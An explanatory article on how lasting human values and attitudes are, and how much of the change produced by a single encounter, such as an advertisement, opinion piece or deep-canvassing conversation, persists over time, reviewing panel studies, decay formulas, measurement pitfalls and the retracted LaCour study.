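# How quickly lasting human values can be changed in one encounter

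## What values are, how stable they are and how lasting change is measured

Values are the general standards, such as honesty, security, freedom and the welfare of others, by which people judge what is worth wanting and how one ought to act. Psychologists usually consider an adult's values fairly durable, and slower to change than opinions about particular policies or people. Yet people have long said that a sermon, an hour with a therapist or a talk with a stranger at the door changed them for good, and conversations with AI chatbots are now another possible cause of such change. An encounter here means a single continuous meeting lasting minutes or hours. How far can one encounter change what a person values, and how much of the change remains weeks, months or years later?

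Suppose a woman named Marta spends an hour on a train talking with a man who came to her country as a refugee. She is moved, and tells her husband that she sees things differently now. To say that her values had changed, we would need to find that a year later she gave more weight to the welfare of strangers than she would have without the conversation, including in matters that have nothing to do with refugees. Her own word would not be enough, and neither would a new answer to one question about refugees.

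### Beliefs, attitudes and values

Suppose Marta thinks her town took in two thousand refugees last year, and the man tells her it was two hundred. Her estimate is a belief about a fact, so it is either true or false, and a reliable figure can correct it in a minute. She also opposes a plan to open a refugee hostel on her street. That is an attitude, a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular object, group, person or policy. Her values are the much more general standards behind this attitude. She ranks the safety of her family's surroundings very high and the welfare of strangers somewhat lower. These values also affect how she votes on taxes, what she teaches her children and whether she stops for a hitchhiker.

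This distinction goes back to the social psychologist Milton Rokeach, whose definition of values Stockard (2014) called the most complete and the most frequently used. Rokeach defined an attitude as an organisation of beliefs about one specific object or situation. A value refers to a desirable end state of existence, such as equality or a world at peace (a "terminal" value), or to a desirable mode of behaviour, such as politeness (an "instrumental" value). On this account, a person has "many thousands of attitudes but only several dozens of values", and the values do much to determine the attitudes. Rokeach therefore ran experiments that tried to change values directly.

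Marta may drop her objection to the hostel because two hundred people seem less of a threat to the street than two thousand. Her attitude has then changed, but her values have not, because she still cares just as much about safety and only judges the risk to be lower. Researchers who ask her only about the hostel cannot distinguish this from a change in what she cares about.

Most researchers now work with the list of values drawn up by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. As Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) set out in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, it has ten basic values in four families:

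- Self-transcendence: universalism and benevolence, which concern the good of people in general and of those close by.
- Self-enhancement: power and achievement.
- Openness to change: self-direction, stimulation and hedonism.
- Conservation: security, conformity and tradition.

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with values that share a motive next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Self-transcendence is opposite self-enhancement, and openness to change is opposite conservation. One of his questionnaires has people rate 57 value terms from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Another describes imaginary people, such as a woman who cares a great deal about success, and asks how much each one resembles the respondent. Everybody holds all ten values to some degree, so researchers look at how each person ranks them. They usually subtract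 the person's average rating first, because rating everything as important doesn't show which values matter most to that person.

The circle also offers a check on whether a change is real. In four longitudinal studies, *The structure of intraindividual value change* found that when one value rises in importance, compatible values rise slightly with it and conflicting values fall. If Marta has really come to care more about strangers, her benevolence score should edge up too, and power and achievement should slip. If only the items closest to the conversation move, she may simply be remembering the conversation. (The check is weaker than it looks. Once researchers have subtracted the average, a rise in one score forces a fall somewhere. But it does not dictate where.)

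### How stable values are when nobody intervenes

Rokeach defined values as enduring beliefs, so stability is part of the definition. To test whether the values people report on questionnaires do endure, researchers usually ask the same people the same questions years apart and correlate the answers. A correlation of 1 means that everyone kept the same place when ranked by how much they prize a value, while 0 means that the old answers don't help predict the new ones.

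Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, followed 270 people aged 20 to 28 at the start. Correlations between earlier and later scores on the ten values averaged .69 over the first four years and .77 over the next four. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, found value priorities "highly stable" over three years among 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75. Values are less stable in teenagers, for whom *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* reports correlations between .30 and .56 over three years.

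The longest of these panels suggests that values are more stable than its raw correlations imply. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) used seven surveys of 1,599 Dutch people over twelve years. The average correlation was .53 from one survey to the next, one to three years later, and .44 over the full twelve years. If real change explained the low figure between neighbouring surveys, the twelve-year figure should have been much lower. Most of the shortfall must therefore be noise: people misread an item, tick in a hurry or feel different that day, and this survey measured two of the values with a single item each. A rough correction is to treat .53 as what the questionnaire would give if nobody changed, and divide .44 by it, which gives an underlying stability of about .83 over twelve years. This is somewhat too high if people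 did change between neighbouring surveys, but it is a better guide than the raw .44.

Stable values still change, but slowly, over decades. In the German panels that Smallenbroek and colleagues analysed, which cover 18 and 26 years, people's values kept developing until about the age of 40, with self-transcendence and conservation becoming more important and self-enhancement less so. In the Dutch panel, too, the youngest generation changed most.

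Contrary to the theory, values are not always more stable than attitudes. In *Stability and change in New Zealanders' political party support*, Satherley, Osborne and Sibley found correlations of .51 to .77 over five years for support for particular parties, which are as high as those for most value scales. An attitude can be very durable when it is supported by an organisation and regular elections.

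### Do changed answers stay changed?

A correlation cannot show whether people who changed their answers stayed changed. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, devised a test for this that compares two simple models of how a person answers the same question year after year. Under "active updating", each answer starts from the last one and adds whatever has happened since, so a change carries over into later answers. Under "settled dispositions", each person has a fixed baseline. Events move an answer away from it, but the next answer starts from the baseline again.

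Two interviews cannot separate these pictures, because either one produces some changed answers. Three can. Suppose the interviews take place in 2010, 2012 and 2014. If changes last, the 2012 answer is the best guide to 2014, and the 2010 answer adds nothing once 2012 is known. If people wander around a fixed baseline, the 2010 answer is every bit as good a guide as the 2012 one. Kiley and Vaisey put this into one equation, in which y₁, y₂ and y₃ are a person's three answers:

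y₃ = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

Here α is a constant, β measures how well the two earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the more recent answer's share of that prediction. A φ of .5 indicates settled dispositions. The closer φ is to 1, the more the changes last.

They ran the test on 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The survey interviewed each of three groups three times over four years. Most values of φ fell between .5 and .6. For 75 of the questions, about 40 per cent, they found no sign of lasting change.

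For example, interviewers asked 2,259 people three times whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Between the first and second interviews, 257 of them changed their answer. If all of those changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, should give the new answer again the third time, because the first answer is as likely as the second to have been the unusual one. In fact 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 people as the evidence of lasting change. Their count is a little low. If every lasting changer keeps the new answer and half of the rest repeat it by chance, 147 implies 37 lasting changers, which is still under 2 per cent of the sample. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, lasting change stays below 1 per cent of people for most questions and below 5 per cent for all of them, and doubling those figures would not change the overall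 result much.

The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, which showed lasting change in years when political leaders were publicly changing sides. Party membership, churchgoing and gun ownership also showed lasting change, which a group or an object helps to maintain. Political outlook (liberal or conservative) and general trust in other people showed lasting change only up to the age of 30.

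Vaisey and Kiley's (2021) follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, used a different statistical method and treated each question in each group as a separate case, giving 536 cases. A model of settled dispositions fitted better in 71 per cent of them and a model of updating in 16 per cent. The rest were inconclusive.

The main challenge came from data covering longer periods. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) drew on six long-running panels from five countries and 428 measures. It found strong support for lasting change over people's lives, though the changes were small compared with the stable differences between people. A later paper, *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, argued that the two camps should have asked how much people change rather than whether they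 change. Across 609 items, it found that change within people is common and generally small, which leaves little for the two camps to dispute.

These results apply to Marta's train only with caution, for two reasons. First, most of the American questions concern attitudes and habits, and only a few come close to values in Schwartz's sense. One of those few, whether children should obey or think for themselves, showed some lasting change. Second, a panel measures how people change in ordinary life. The low rate of lasting change it found doesn't limit what an unusual hour might do, because hardly anyone in the sample will have had one.

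### What migration, parenthood and war do

There is less evidence than one might expect that major events, such as moving to a new country or having a first child, change people's values a great deal. They should if an hour's talk can shift values. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (2019), a review of 25 adult samples, found that values were moderately to highly stable even through potentially life-changing transitions. The changes were small and seldom went in the direction theory predicted.

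Zotova (2020) measured the values of migrants on arrival in Russia and again 18 months later. Universalism rose from 3.5 to 4.2, achievement from 4.0 to 4.6 and conformity from 4.4 to 4.9, while tradition fell from 3.3 to 2.9. Self-direction hardly changed. These shifts are considerable, but two sets of averages 18 months apart cannot show how the same people would have answered had they stayed at home.

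*How Entry into Parenthood Shapes Gender Role Attitudes* (Grinza, Devicienti and colleagues, 2017) followed British parents and found that women's views on gender roles shifted only some time after the birth, and that the shift was large mainly among parents who had held progressive views before. These are attitudes, not values, but the delay suggests that months of living in a new arrangement changed them, rather than the birth itself.

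War and terror change values faster, and some of the changes fade. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* reports that young Israelis gave more weight to security, tradition and power during the 2006 war with Lebanon, and less to benevolence and universalism. Finnish adolescents valued security more after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but soon returned to their previous level. *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that two weeks into Poland's first Covid lockdown, concern for security and for the welfare of others had risen, but by four weeks it was already subsiding. Some other shifts, such as a rise in humility, were present at both dates.

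Some political scientists take such swings as a sign that values are less fixed than psychologists suppose, and that the values people report depend partly on what is on their minds at the time. Ciuk (2011), in *Value System Stability in the Mass Public*, tested this idea in an experiment and found that small changes in the information around a question changed people's answers. The answers changed more when people rated each value separately than when they had to rank values against each other, and usually two values switched positions while the rest of the order stayed the same. Ciuk also compared American surveys from 1994, 2003 and 2005. The order of values shifted temporarily after the 2001 attacks, and Ciuk suggests that the attacks may only have made certain values easier to call to mind.

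That reading fits both the Finnish case and Marta on the platform. The refugee's story is fresh in her mind, so she is thinking about the welfare of strangers, and a questionnaire given to her then will measure a mixture of her values and her recent thoughts. Separating the two requires measuring again after some time has passed.

### Measuring a lasting effect

Nobody can observe what Marta's values would have been if she had done the crossword instead, so researchers compare groups. They randomly assign a large number of people to have the conversation or not, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance. Ideally, the comparison group has a control conversation that is just as long and friendly, with a similar partner, but on a subject unrelated to the value in question. Otherwise the experiment may only show that people feel generous after an hour of somebody's attention. Everyone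 answers the same questions straight afterwards and again at a follow-up, months or a year later.

Suppose 400 people take part, 200 in each group, and rate the importance of strangers' welfare from 0 to 100.

| Average rating | Before | Straight after | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a refugee | 50 | 58 | 54 |
| Control conversation | 50 | 52 | 52.5 |
| Difference | 0 | 6 | 1.5 |

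The treated group rose 8 points, but the control group rose 2 without hearing anything about refugees, so the immediate effect is 6 points. After a year the difference is 1.5 points. The retained share is the later effect divided by the immediate one, which here is 1.5/6, or 25 per cent. If the effect shrank by the same proportion each month, it had a half-life of six months. To compare results from different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary. With an SD of 20 points, the effect was 0.30 SD at first and 0.075 SD a year later.

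We can't tell from these numbers whether the conversation had a lasting effect. With 200 people in each group and an SD of 20, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 2 points between the averages (20 × √(2/200) = 2). The immediate effect is three times that size, so it is probably not due to chance, but the later effect is smaller than 2 points. To have the customary 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 1.5 points, the experiment would need about 2,800 people in each group, all of whom answer a year later. For the same reason, a small study that finds no effect at follow-up has not shown that the effect vanished.

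### Four ways of being misled

Demand effects are changes in answers that come from guessing what the researcher wants. If Marta gets a questionnaire about the welfare of strangers just after spending an hour with a likeable refugee, she would probably see the connection. Comparison with the control group does not remove this effect, because people who talked about cooking have no such connection to notice. To reduce demand effects, researchers can make the follow-up look like an unrelated survey, or observe people's behaviour as well as their answers. Demand effects can also make the retained share look too small. If 3 of the 6 points in the example were politeness, and the politeness had worn off after a year, the true immediate effect was 3 points and people kept half of it, not a quarter.

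Regression to the mean is the tendency of people who give extreme answers the first time to give less extreme ones the second time, even if their values haven't changed. With a correlation of .53 between surveys, as in the Dutch panel, people who first score 20 points below the average will on average score only about 11 below it the next time. If researchers gave those people a talk that did nothing and then surveyed them again, they would still record an average gain of about 9 points. Random assignment deals with this because the control group makes the same gain, but a before-and-after comparison without a control group can't correct for it.

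Random assignment doesn't protect against selective dropout, because people drop out after the groups have formed. Dropout is heavy in long studies. The Dutch panel had values data for 6,700 people in 2008, and the 1,599 who answered every time were older and slightly better educated. Lönnqvist, Leikas and colleagues (2015), in *The mixed blessings of migration*, began with 225 people about to move from Russia to Finland and had 85 left three years after the move. Selective dropout could make the refugee conversation seem to work even if it had no effect and both full groups averaged 52.5 after a year. If the conversation irritated 40 of the 200 people who had it, and these 40, who average 40 points, ignored the follow-up letter, the remaining 160 would average 55.6. The experimenter would then report a lasting effect of 3 points that does not exist. Careful experimenters therefore compare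 how many people left each group and what those people had answered at the start.

Averages can also hide a few large changes. An average difference of 1.5 points after a year might mean that all 200 people moved by 1.5 points, which none of them would notice, or that 190 stayed the same and 10 moved by 30 points, which could alter how those ten live. Leijen and colleagues correlated each person's ranking of the values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The average correlation was .61, but one person's was −.97, which means the order had almost reversed. Two questionnaires aren't enough to establish that this person's values really changed, because someone who misread the scale once could produce the same result. A further follow-up would help, since someone who had really changed should still give the new answers, while someone who had misread the scale should return to answers close to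 the old ones.

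## How quickly the effects of messages and advertisements fade

The six-month half-life in the refugee conversation example is based on the assumption that the effect shrinks steadily, but real effects rarely fade so evenly. Most of what researchers know about fading comes from studies of campaign advertisements, newspaper articles and short arguments in surveys, which are cheap to show to thousands of people. Because these messages are meant to change attitudes or votes, the studies can't settle how fast a change in someone's values would fade. They do show how much of the effect of a single exposure remains after days or weeks, and which kinds of change last longest.

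### Two formulas for fading

If an effect halves in every period of length h, the retained share after time t is

r(t) = 2^(−t/h)

For the refugee conversation, with h at six months, this leaves about 6 per cent after two years. The effect keeps halving until nobody could measure it. But part of a change may not fade at all, or may fade so slowly that researchers can't tell the difference. Writing f for that part gives a second formula:

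r(t) = f + (1 − f) · 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the half-life of the fading part only.

American election advertising shows why f matters. Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, estimated a half-life of about four days for the television advertisements of the 2000 presidential race. They also estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of an advertisement's effect was left after six weeks. With a constant half-life of four days, practically nothing would be left by then:

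| Days since the advertisement | Share left with no lasting part | Share left with a lasting part of 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 54% |
| 7 | 30% | 35% |
| 14 | 9% | 15% |
| 28 | 0.8% | 8% |
| 42 | 0.07% | 7% |

After a week the two columns are too close to distinguish in an ordinary experiment, but after six weeks one is a hundred times the other. So a follow-up at one week, which many experiments use, is little help in predicting what will be left in the long run. Nor is f permanent in any strong sense, since a part with a half-life of five years would look just as flat over six weeks.

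### Election advertising

Hill and colleagues got these estimates by matching about 12,000 telephone interviews from the last two months of the 2000 campaign with daily records of the advertisements in each person's area. Some people were interviewed just after a burst of advertisements for George W. Bush, others after a burst for Al Gore or a weekend with few advertisements. Comparing their answers shows how much an advertisement from a day, a week or a month earlier still affected which candidate people preferred.

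The four-day half-life is uncertain, because Hill and colleagues tried several curves from research on memory and got half-lives from 2 to 11 days. A constant half-life of 11 days would also leave 7 per cent of the effect after six weeks, but the effect would fade too slowly at the start, and that curve fitted the data slightly less well. The first drop may be even steeper than a four-day half-life implies. Per viewing, advertisements from the day of the interview had 38 times the impact of those from the six weeks before, whereas a constant four-day half-life would make the ratio about 8.

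Hill and colleagues then studied the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, using data from 3,002 people in five states. The effects of advertising had a half-life of only one or two days, and they found no effect beyond about five days. Few of those races had much early advertising, though, so they could easily have missed a small lasting effect. A two-to-one lead in advertising moved preferences by about 2.5 pp on the same day, about five times the 0.5 pp in the presidential race.

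A message can change what people do even if its effect fades within days. In county voting results from 2000, advertisements shown the day before the election had about 28 times the impact per viewing of those shown in the previous six weeks. They changed how people voted, even if those people might have voted the other way a week later.

These advertisements were not assigned at random, so something else that rose and fell with them could explain part of the pattern. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) avoided this problem with an experiment in the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, which randomized when the incumbent's advertisements started in each media market and how many ran. The television and radio time cost about $2 million, and a telephone poll tracked opinion during the campaign. *The Minimal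 Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) puts the immediate effect of the television advertisements at 5.4 percentage points and the later effect at −0.2 points, with most of the change gone within a week.

The margin of error for the later figure extends up to 2.6 percentage points. So even this large experiment can't rule out that nearly half the effect lasted, or that 7 per cent of it did, which would be 0.4 percentage points.

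### Articles, arguments and party cues

A thirty-second advertisement is a weak model for an hour's conversation. Surveys allow longer and more varied messages, and researchers can easily question the same people again. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017) reports 18 such experiments, with 60 comparisons between a treated group and a control group. People spent five to ten minutes on a survey that contained a short text, graph or video, and answered questions immediately and again about ten days later. On average, 44 per cent of the immediate effect remained.

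The average covers very different results, and the size of the immediate effect did not predict how much remained. Among people who saw research on whether the death penalty deters murder, 93 per cent of the effect remained. A question about gun control that stressed either public safety or individual rights had a large immediate effect, but Coppock could detect none of it ten days later.

The 44 per cent may be too high for the general public. Fifteen of the experiments used workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks and answer many surveys. Coppock ran three of the designs both there and with a nationally representative sample. For messages about free trade, 49 per cent of the effect lasted among the online workers and 12 per cent in the representative sample. For senators' statements about government spending, the figures were 60 and 21 per cent. For the third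 design, on political polarisation, they were about equal. These estimates are rough, but people who are paid to read survey texts may well read them more carefully than others do.

*The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) describes in detail one of these experiments, which provides the clearest evidence that part of the effect lasts. In it, 3,567 online workers were given either nothing or one of five published opinion pieces, on railway spending, climate change, a flat tax, health care for veterans or Wall Street. Reading one took two to four minutes and moved opinion on its subject by 0.4 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. After 10 days 52 per cent of the effect was left, and after 30 days 50 per cent. If the effect had a constant half-life, only 14 per cent would have been left by day 30. About half of it must therefore have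 faded within days, and the rest hardly faded during that month. In a parallel experiment with 2,169 journalists, congressional staff and other policy professionals, the immediate effects were smaller, but again about half was left after 10 days.

All five pieces argued from the same libertarian outlook, which favours less government spending and more private choice. If readers of the Wall Street piece had come to value economic freedom more, they should also have moved towards the libertarian side on railways, veterans and taxes, but they hardly did. Of the 20 effects on subjects that a piece did not discuss, 18 were too small to distinguish from chance, and one of the other two was a move away from the libertarian side. The researchers could have missed a slight change in values, but the lasting half of the effect looks like a new opinion about one subject, with little change in readers'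 general standards.

Telling people which politicians support a policy can affect their opinion of it for days. Tappin and Hewitt (2021), in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, asked Americans about five policies, such as foreign aid and auditing the central bank. For each policy, they randomly decided whether to show the person where Donald Trump and Barack Obama stood on it. This information moved people about half a point on a seven-point scale towards their own side's position. Among the 773 who answered again three days later, about half of the effect remained. It was no weaker among those who hadn't been asked for their opinion the first time, so it can't have come from remembering an earlier answer. It is unknown whether the remaining half would have lasted a month, as it did with the opinion pieces.

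Experiments with Fox News and MSNBC items about breaking up large technology companies show how uneven these results can be. After watching a video from MSNBC, the more left-wing channel, viewers wanted to break up on average 0.49 more companies out of nine than a control group did, and a week later the difference was 0.23. A Fox video had the opposite effect, 0.31 fewer companies, but the 0.11 left after a week could have been chance. When people read articles instead, the Fox effect disappeared within the week, while the MSNBC effect did not shrink. With samples of one or two thousand people, these contrasts may be mostly noise.

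### Does repeating a message make it last?

*Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* (2025) followed 2,588 people through five surveys after they had received either one or three messages about climate change. A week after treatment, 32 per cent of the effect remained among people who had received one message, and 83 per cent among those who had received three. After eight weeks this advantage had gone, and only 6 to 8 per cent of people in either group remained persuaded. Three messages also did not persuade more strongly than one in absolute terms.

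If that 6 to 8 per cent is a share of the immediate effect, the figures for a single message fit the second formula with a half-life of just under four days and a lasting part of about 7 per cent. That is very close to the estimate for presidential advertising, which came from quite different data. The lasting part of the opinion pieces' effect was much larger, at about half, although nobody followed those readers beyond a month.

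Communication Currents, a magazine on communication research, reports a more hopeful result for repetition. People who read one news article with a particular slant still showed its influence after two weeks, but not after six. Those who read several over the first two weeks were still influenced at week six, four weeks after the last article. In the climate experiment, three messages also had an advantage soon after treatment, and it took eight weeks to disappear, so a follow-up at four weeks may have come too early to see the effect end.

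### Campaign contact close to an election

Outside a survey, people also hear opposing messages. Kalla and Broockman collected 40 field experiments on campaign mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertisements, and added nine studies of their own with a large canvassing organisation. Their best estimate of the effect on vote choice was zero for contact in the last two months before a general election. More exactly, they estimated from the 40 earlier experiments that such contact persuades about one voter in 800, and at most about one in 175. For personal contact alone, including their own studies, the average effect was 0.58 percentage points, with a margin of error from −0.5 to 1.7.

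Their own experiments isolated the effect of a conversation unusually well. To reduce demand effects, the organisation first enrolled voters in an online survey that had dozens of questions and looked unrelated to the canvassing. Canvassers then had either a political conversation or a placebo conversation with the people who opened the door, and both groups were later invited back to the survey.

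Contact with voters sometimes raised support for a candidate when the election was still far off, but the effect then shrank. In Ohio in late August 2016, a visit raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by 5.9 percentage points (pp). By the election, the effect on the same voters was −0.2 pp, and visits nearer the election had no immediate effect. In a 2015 campaign for a seat in the Washington state legislature, the effect likewise fell from 5.8 pp to 1.9 pp.

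Contact also worked where voters could not simply follow their party. In referendums, the average effect was about 3 percentage points. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, a visit raised support for the organisation's candidate by about 11 percentage points, measured a week later. In the last week of the campaign the estimate was 9 percentage points, but so few people were answering by then that the result could have been due to chance.

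One exception close to a general election comes from Oregon in 2008. A group that supports abortion rights surveyed voters to find those who agreed with it, then wrote to tell them that their Republican senator did not consistently share their view. Many had believed that the senator did. The letter shifted the vote by 3.9 percentage points against the senator by correcting that belief, without changing the voters' values. Kalla and Broockman warn that few campaigns could repeat this, because most voters don't answer surveys and few candidates hold views so different from their supporters'. They are more hopeful about doorstep conversations built on psychological theory, of which deep canvassing is the best known.

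### Why persuasion fades or lasts

One explanation is forgetting. Hill and colleagues distinguish two ways of forming an opinion. Some people form one only when asked, from whatever they happen to remember, so a message stops affecting them once they forget it. Others update their opinion as each message arrives, so they may still dislike a candidate after forgetting why. A population with both kinds of people would show the pattern the second formula describes, a large effect that fades fast and a small one that lasts.

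Some evidence directly supports the role of memory. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025) tested a text that prepares people for misleading claims about climate scientists. Participants saw the claims immediately, 10 days later or 30 days later, and some reread the text on day 10. Boosters aimed at memory made the protection last longer.

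Counter-messages are a second cause of fading, and they fit the election experiments well. Voters in Ohio heard arguments from both sides all autumn and had a party label to guide their choice, while few readers of an opinion piece about railway spending will have come across a reply in the following month. Forgetting alone can't explain why the same kind of visit that worked in August had no effect near the election, even immediately afterward.

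Fading demand effects could account for some of the early drop. Coppock tested a related worry in the experiment with opinion pieces. At the first follow-up, half of the participants read another, distracting piece, meant to make them less sure what the researchers wanted to hear. The extra piece made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the half of the effect that remained was real, but it doesn't show whether the half that had faded was real too.

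What a message does to an opinion matters too. Coppock treats a person's answer to a question as a weighted sum:

Y = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …

Each c is a consideration for or against, and each w is the weight it carries when the person answers. Suppose that in Marta's view of the refugee hostel, the safety of her street has a weight of 0.5 and the needs of refugees a weight of 0.2. A leaflet that only describes how refugees live might raise the second weight to 0.5 for an evening, but the weight falls back as other things occupy her. Researchers call this framing, because the leaflet tells her nothing new. A report that burglaries did not rise in towns with similar hostels is information, and adds a new, third consideration. Its weight will also fall as the report becomes less fresh in her mind, but the consideration stays with her.

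Coppock sorted the 18 experiments on this basis into those whose effects should last poorly, moderately or well, and the effects kept 18, 34 and 58 per cent of their initial size, respectively. Coppock had registered the predictions for ten of the experiments in advance. The sorting involved judgement. Informative messages also tend to be longer and take more thought, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the content from the effect of the attention people gave it.

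This result is discouraging for attempts to change values. Valuing the welfare of strangers more roughly means giving it more weight in many decisions, and changes in weight faded fastest. The longer-lasting messages changed what people knew and what they thought of a policy, which doesn't require a change in values. Coppock's weights describe what is on someone's mind during a survey, though, and a standing priority built up over years is more than that.

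The last explanation, from the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, is that people who examine an argument closely form lasting opinions, while those who go by surface features, such as the number of arguments, form weak ones. Hill and colleagues cite an experiment by Dennis Chong and James Druckman in which strong arguments about urban growth had mostly lost their effect after 21 days, except among a small group who scored highest on a test of how much they enjoy thinking. Older laboratory studies made effects last longer by having people write out their reactions to a message, or by confronting them with what their views implied about their values, as Rokeach did. If this explanation is right, an hour of conversation with a person or an AI should have a more lasting effect than an advertisement, because it is hard to take part in a conversation without thinking.

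### The sleeper effect

Persuasion sometimes grows with time, which psychologists since the 1940s have called the sleeper effect. It can arise when people receive a persuasive message together with a reason to distrust it, known as a discounting cue. Suppose that as Marta leaves the train, another passenger tells her that the man's story was invented, so she dismisses the story. Two months later she remembers it vividly but no longer connects it with the warning, and it has influenced her after all. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies the same idea to news stories labeled as disputed, where people remember the story but no longer connect it with the label.

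Attempts to produce the sleeper effect have often failed. None of Coppock's 18 experiments found a message that did nothing at first and worked later, though Coppock concedes that few of them are likely to have met the conditions for the effect. Kumkale and Albarracín's *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* pooled the available experiments and found that persuasion increased over time when both the arguments and the discounting cue had made a strong impression at first. The increase was greater when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when the cue came after the message.

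The decay formula shows how this can happen without any message gaining strength. Say the refugee's story alone would move Marta 8 points, with a half-life of 20 days, and the warning subtracts 6 points, with a half-life of 5 days. The net effect is 2 points at first. By day 10 the story still adds 5.7 points but the warning subtracts only 1.5, so the net effect has doubled to about 4. After that the net effect shrinks as the story's effect fades, and by day 40 it is back to 2 points.

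## Deep canvassing and other conversations between strangers

In a deep canvass, a canvasser and a stranger talk for about ten minutes, at the door or by phone, and tell each other personal stories without judging what the other says. The canvasser listens more than they argue. Researchers have found that some of the effects last for months, whereas the effect of an ordinary campaign visit, in which the canvasser mostly makes the case for a candidate, seldom lasts until election day. Deep canvassing therefore provides some of the best evidence from everyday settings of what one conversation with a stranger can change.

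### What happens in a deep canvass

People's Action Institute, an American network of campaign groups, used deep canvassing to win support for including unauthorized immigrants in public health care. People's Action Institute's *Building a Bigger We* (2020) gives the procedure. Suppose a canvasser named Daniel follows it at Marta's door, to talk about the refugee hostel:

1. Daniel says what he has come about and asks what Marta thinks of the hostel, and why. He shows neither approval nor disapproval of her answer.
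2. He asks whether she knows any refugees and, if so, what happened to them. He then tells her about one he knows, and asks whether she can relate to anything in the story.
3. He asks about a time when she or someone close to her badly needed help, and tells a story of that kind about himself.
4. Only now does he explain why he supports the hostel.
5. He points out any tension in what she has said, for instance that she admires the refugees she knows but wants none on her street, and asks what she makes of it.
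6. He returns to the worries she raised at the start, such as burglaries, and answers them where he can.
7. He asks for her opinion again, and whether and why the conversation has changed it.

The reasons for this order are psychological. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) explains that people resist persuasion partly because giving way would mean admitting a mistake or feeling manipulated. If Daniel began with arguments, Marta would start thinking of replies. A story is harder to argue with, and someone who hasn't been criticised has less to defend. Ideally, Marta draws the conclusion herself and says it aloud. By answering the last question, she rehearses any change of mind, which should help it last, but Kalla and Broockman did not test that step separately.

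### The study by LaCour and Green

The first famous evidence for the method was fabricated. In December 2014 the journal *Science* published a paper by Michael LaCour, a doctoral student in Los Angeles, and Donald Green, a professor at Columbia University. It reported that a 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser made voters much more favourable to gay people, and that the change lasted at least nine months.

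David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, two graduate students at Berkeley, were impressed by the study and planned to extend it. According to *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015), when the students launched a pilot in May 2015, a far smaller share of people agreed to take their survey than the 12 per cent LaCour had reported. They asked the survey firm they believed had done the work how it had achieved the higher rate. The firm had never heard of the project, or of the employee they asked for.

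They then went back to LaCour's data, in which people had rated their feelings towards gay men and lesbians on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). LaCour had supposedly recruited two separate groups in Los Angeles County, but the first ratings in both had the same distribution as those in a 2012 national survey. The later ratings looked like the first ones with random noise added, and they were far too stable. In one group, first and second ratings correlated at about .96, while people's answers about their values in the Dutch panel correlated at .53 from one survey to the next.

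Green, who had never checked the original survey records, asked *Science* to retract the paper, and it did so on 28 May. LaCour denied the accusations, but PBS's *Face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says* reported that he had no proof because the original data had been destroyed. In Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025), Green said that fabricated data had been added to an existing dataset.

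### The Miami experiment

Broockman and Kalla went ahead with their own experiment, reported in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). Miami-Dade County had recently banned discrimination against transgender people, and two campaign groups, one of which had also worked with LaCour, feared a backlash. In June 2015 the groups' volunteers and staff went door to door to talk about the ban, and Broockman and Kalla measured the results.

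Broockman and Kalla wrote to 68,378 registered voters, inviting them to an online survey on many subjects. They randomly assigned half of the 1,825 who answered to a deep canvass and the other half to a placebo conversation about recycling. The canvassers found 501 of these people at home. Broockman and Kalla then invited all 501 to further surveys 3 days, 3 weeks, 6 weeks and 3 months later. In each survey, they hid a few questions about transgender people among dozens of others. The last survey received 385 responses.

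The conversations raised ratings of transgender people by about 10 points on the feeling thermometer. For comparison, Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. On an index of several questions, the canvassed group was more accepting at every follow-up, including the one at three months. The effect appeared among both Democrats and Republicans, whether or not the canvasser was transgender.

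The results for the anti-discrimination law are less clear. People rated their support for it from −3 to +3. After 3 days and 3 weeks, the canvassed group supported it no more than the placebo group did. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people did not know what "transgender" meant, so they added a definition from the six-week survey onwards. In that survey, the canvassed group was 0.36 points more supportive than the placebo group. Everyone then watched an advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups, but a gap of 0.40 points remained. By three months, the effect of the advertisement had worn off and the gap was 0.30 points.

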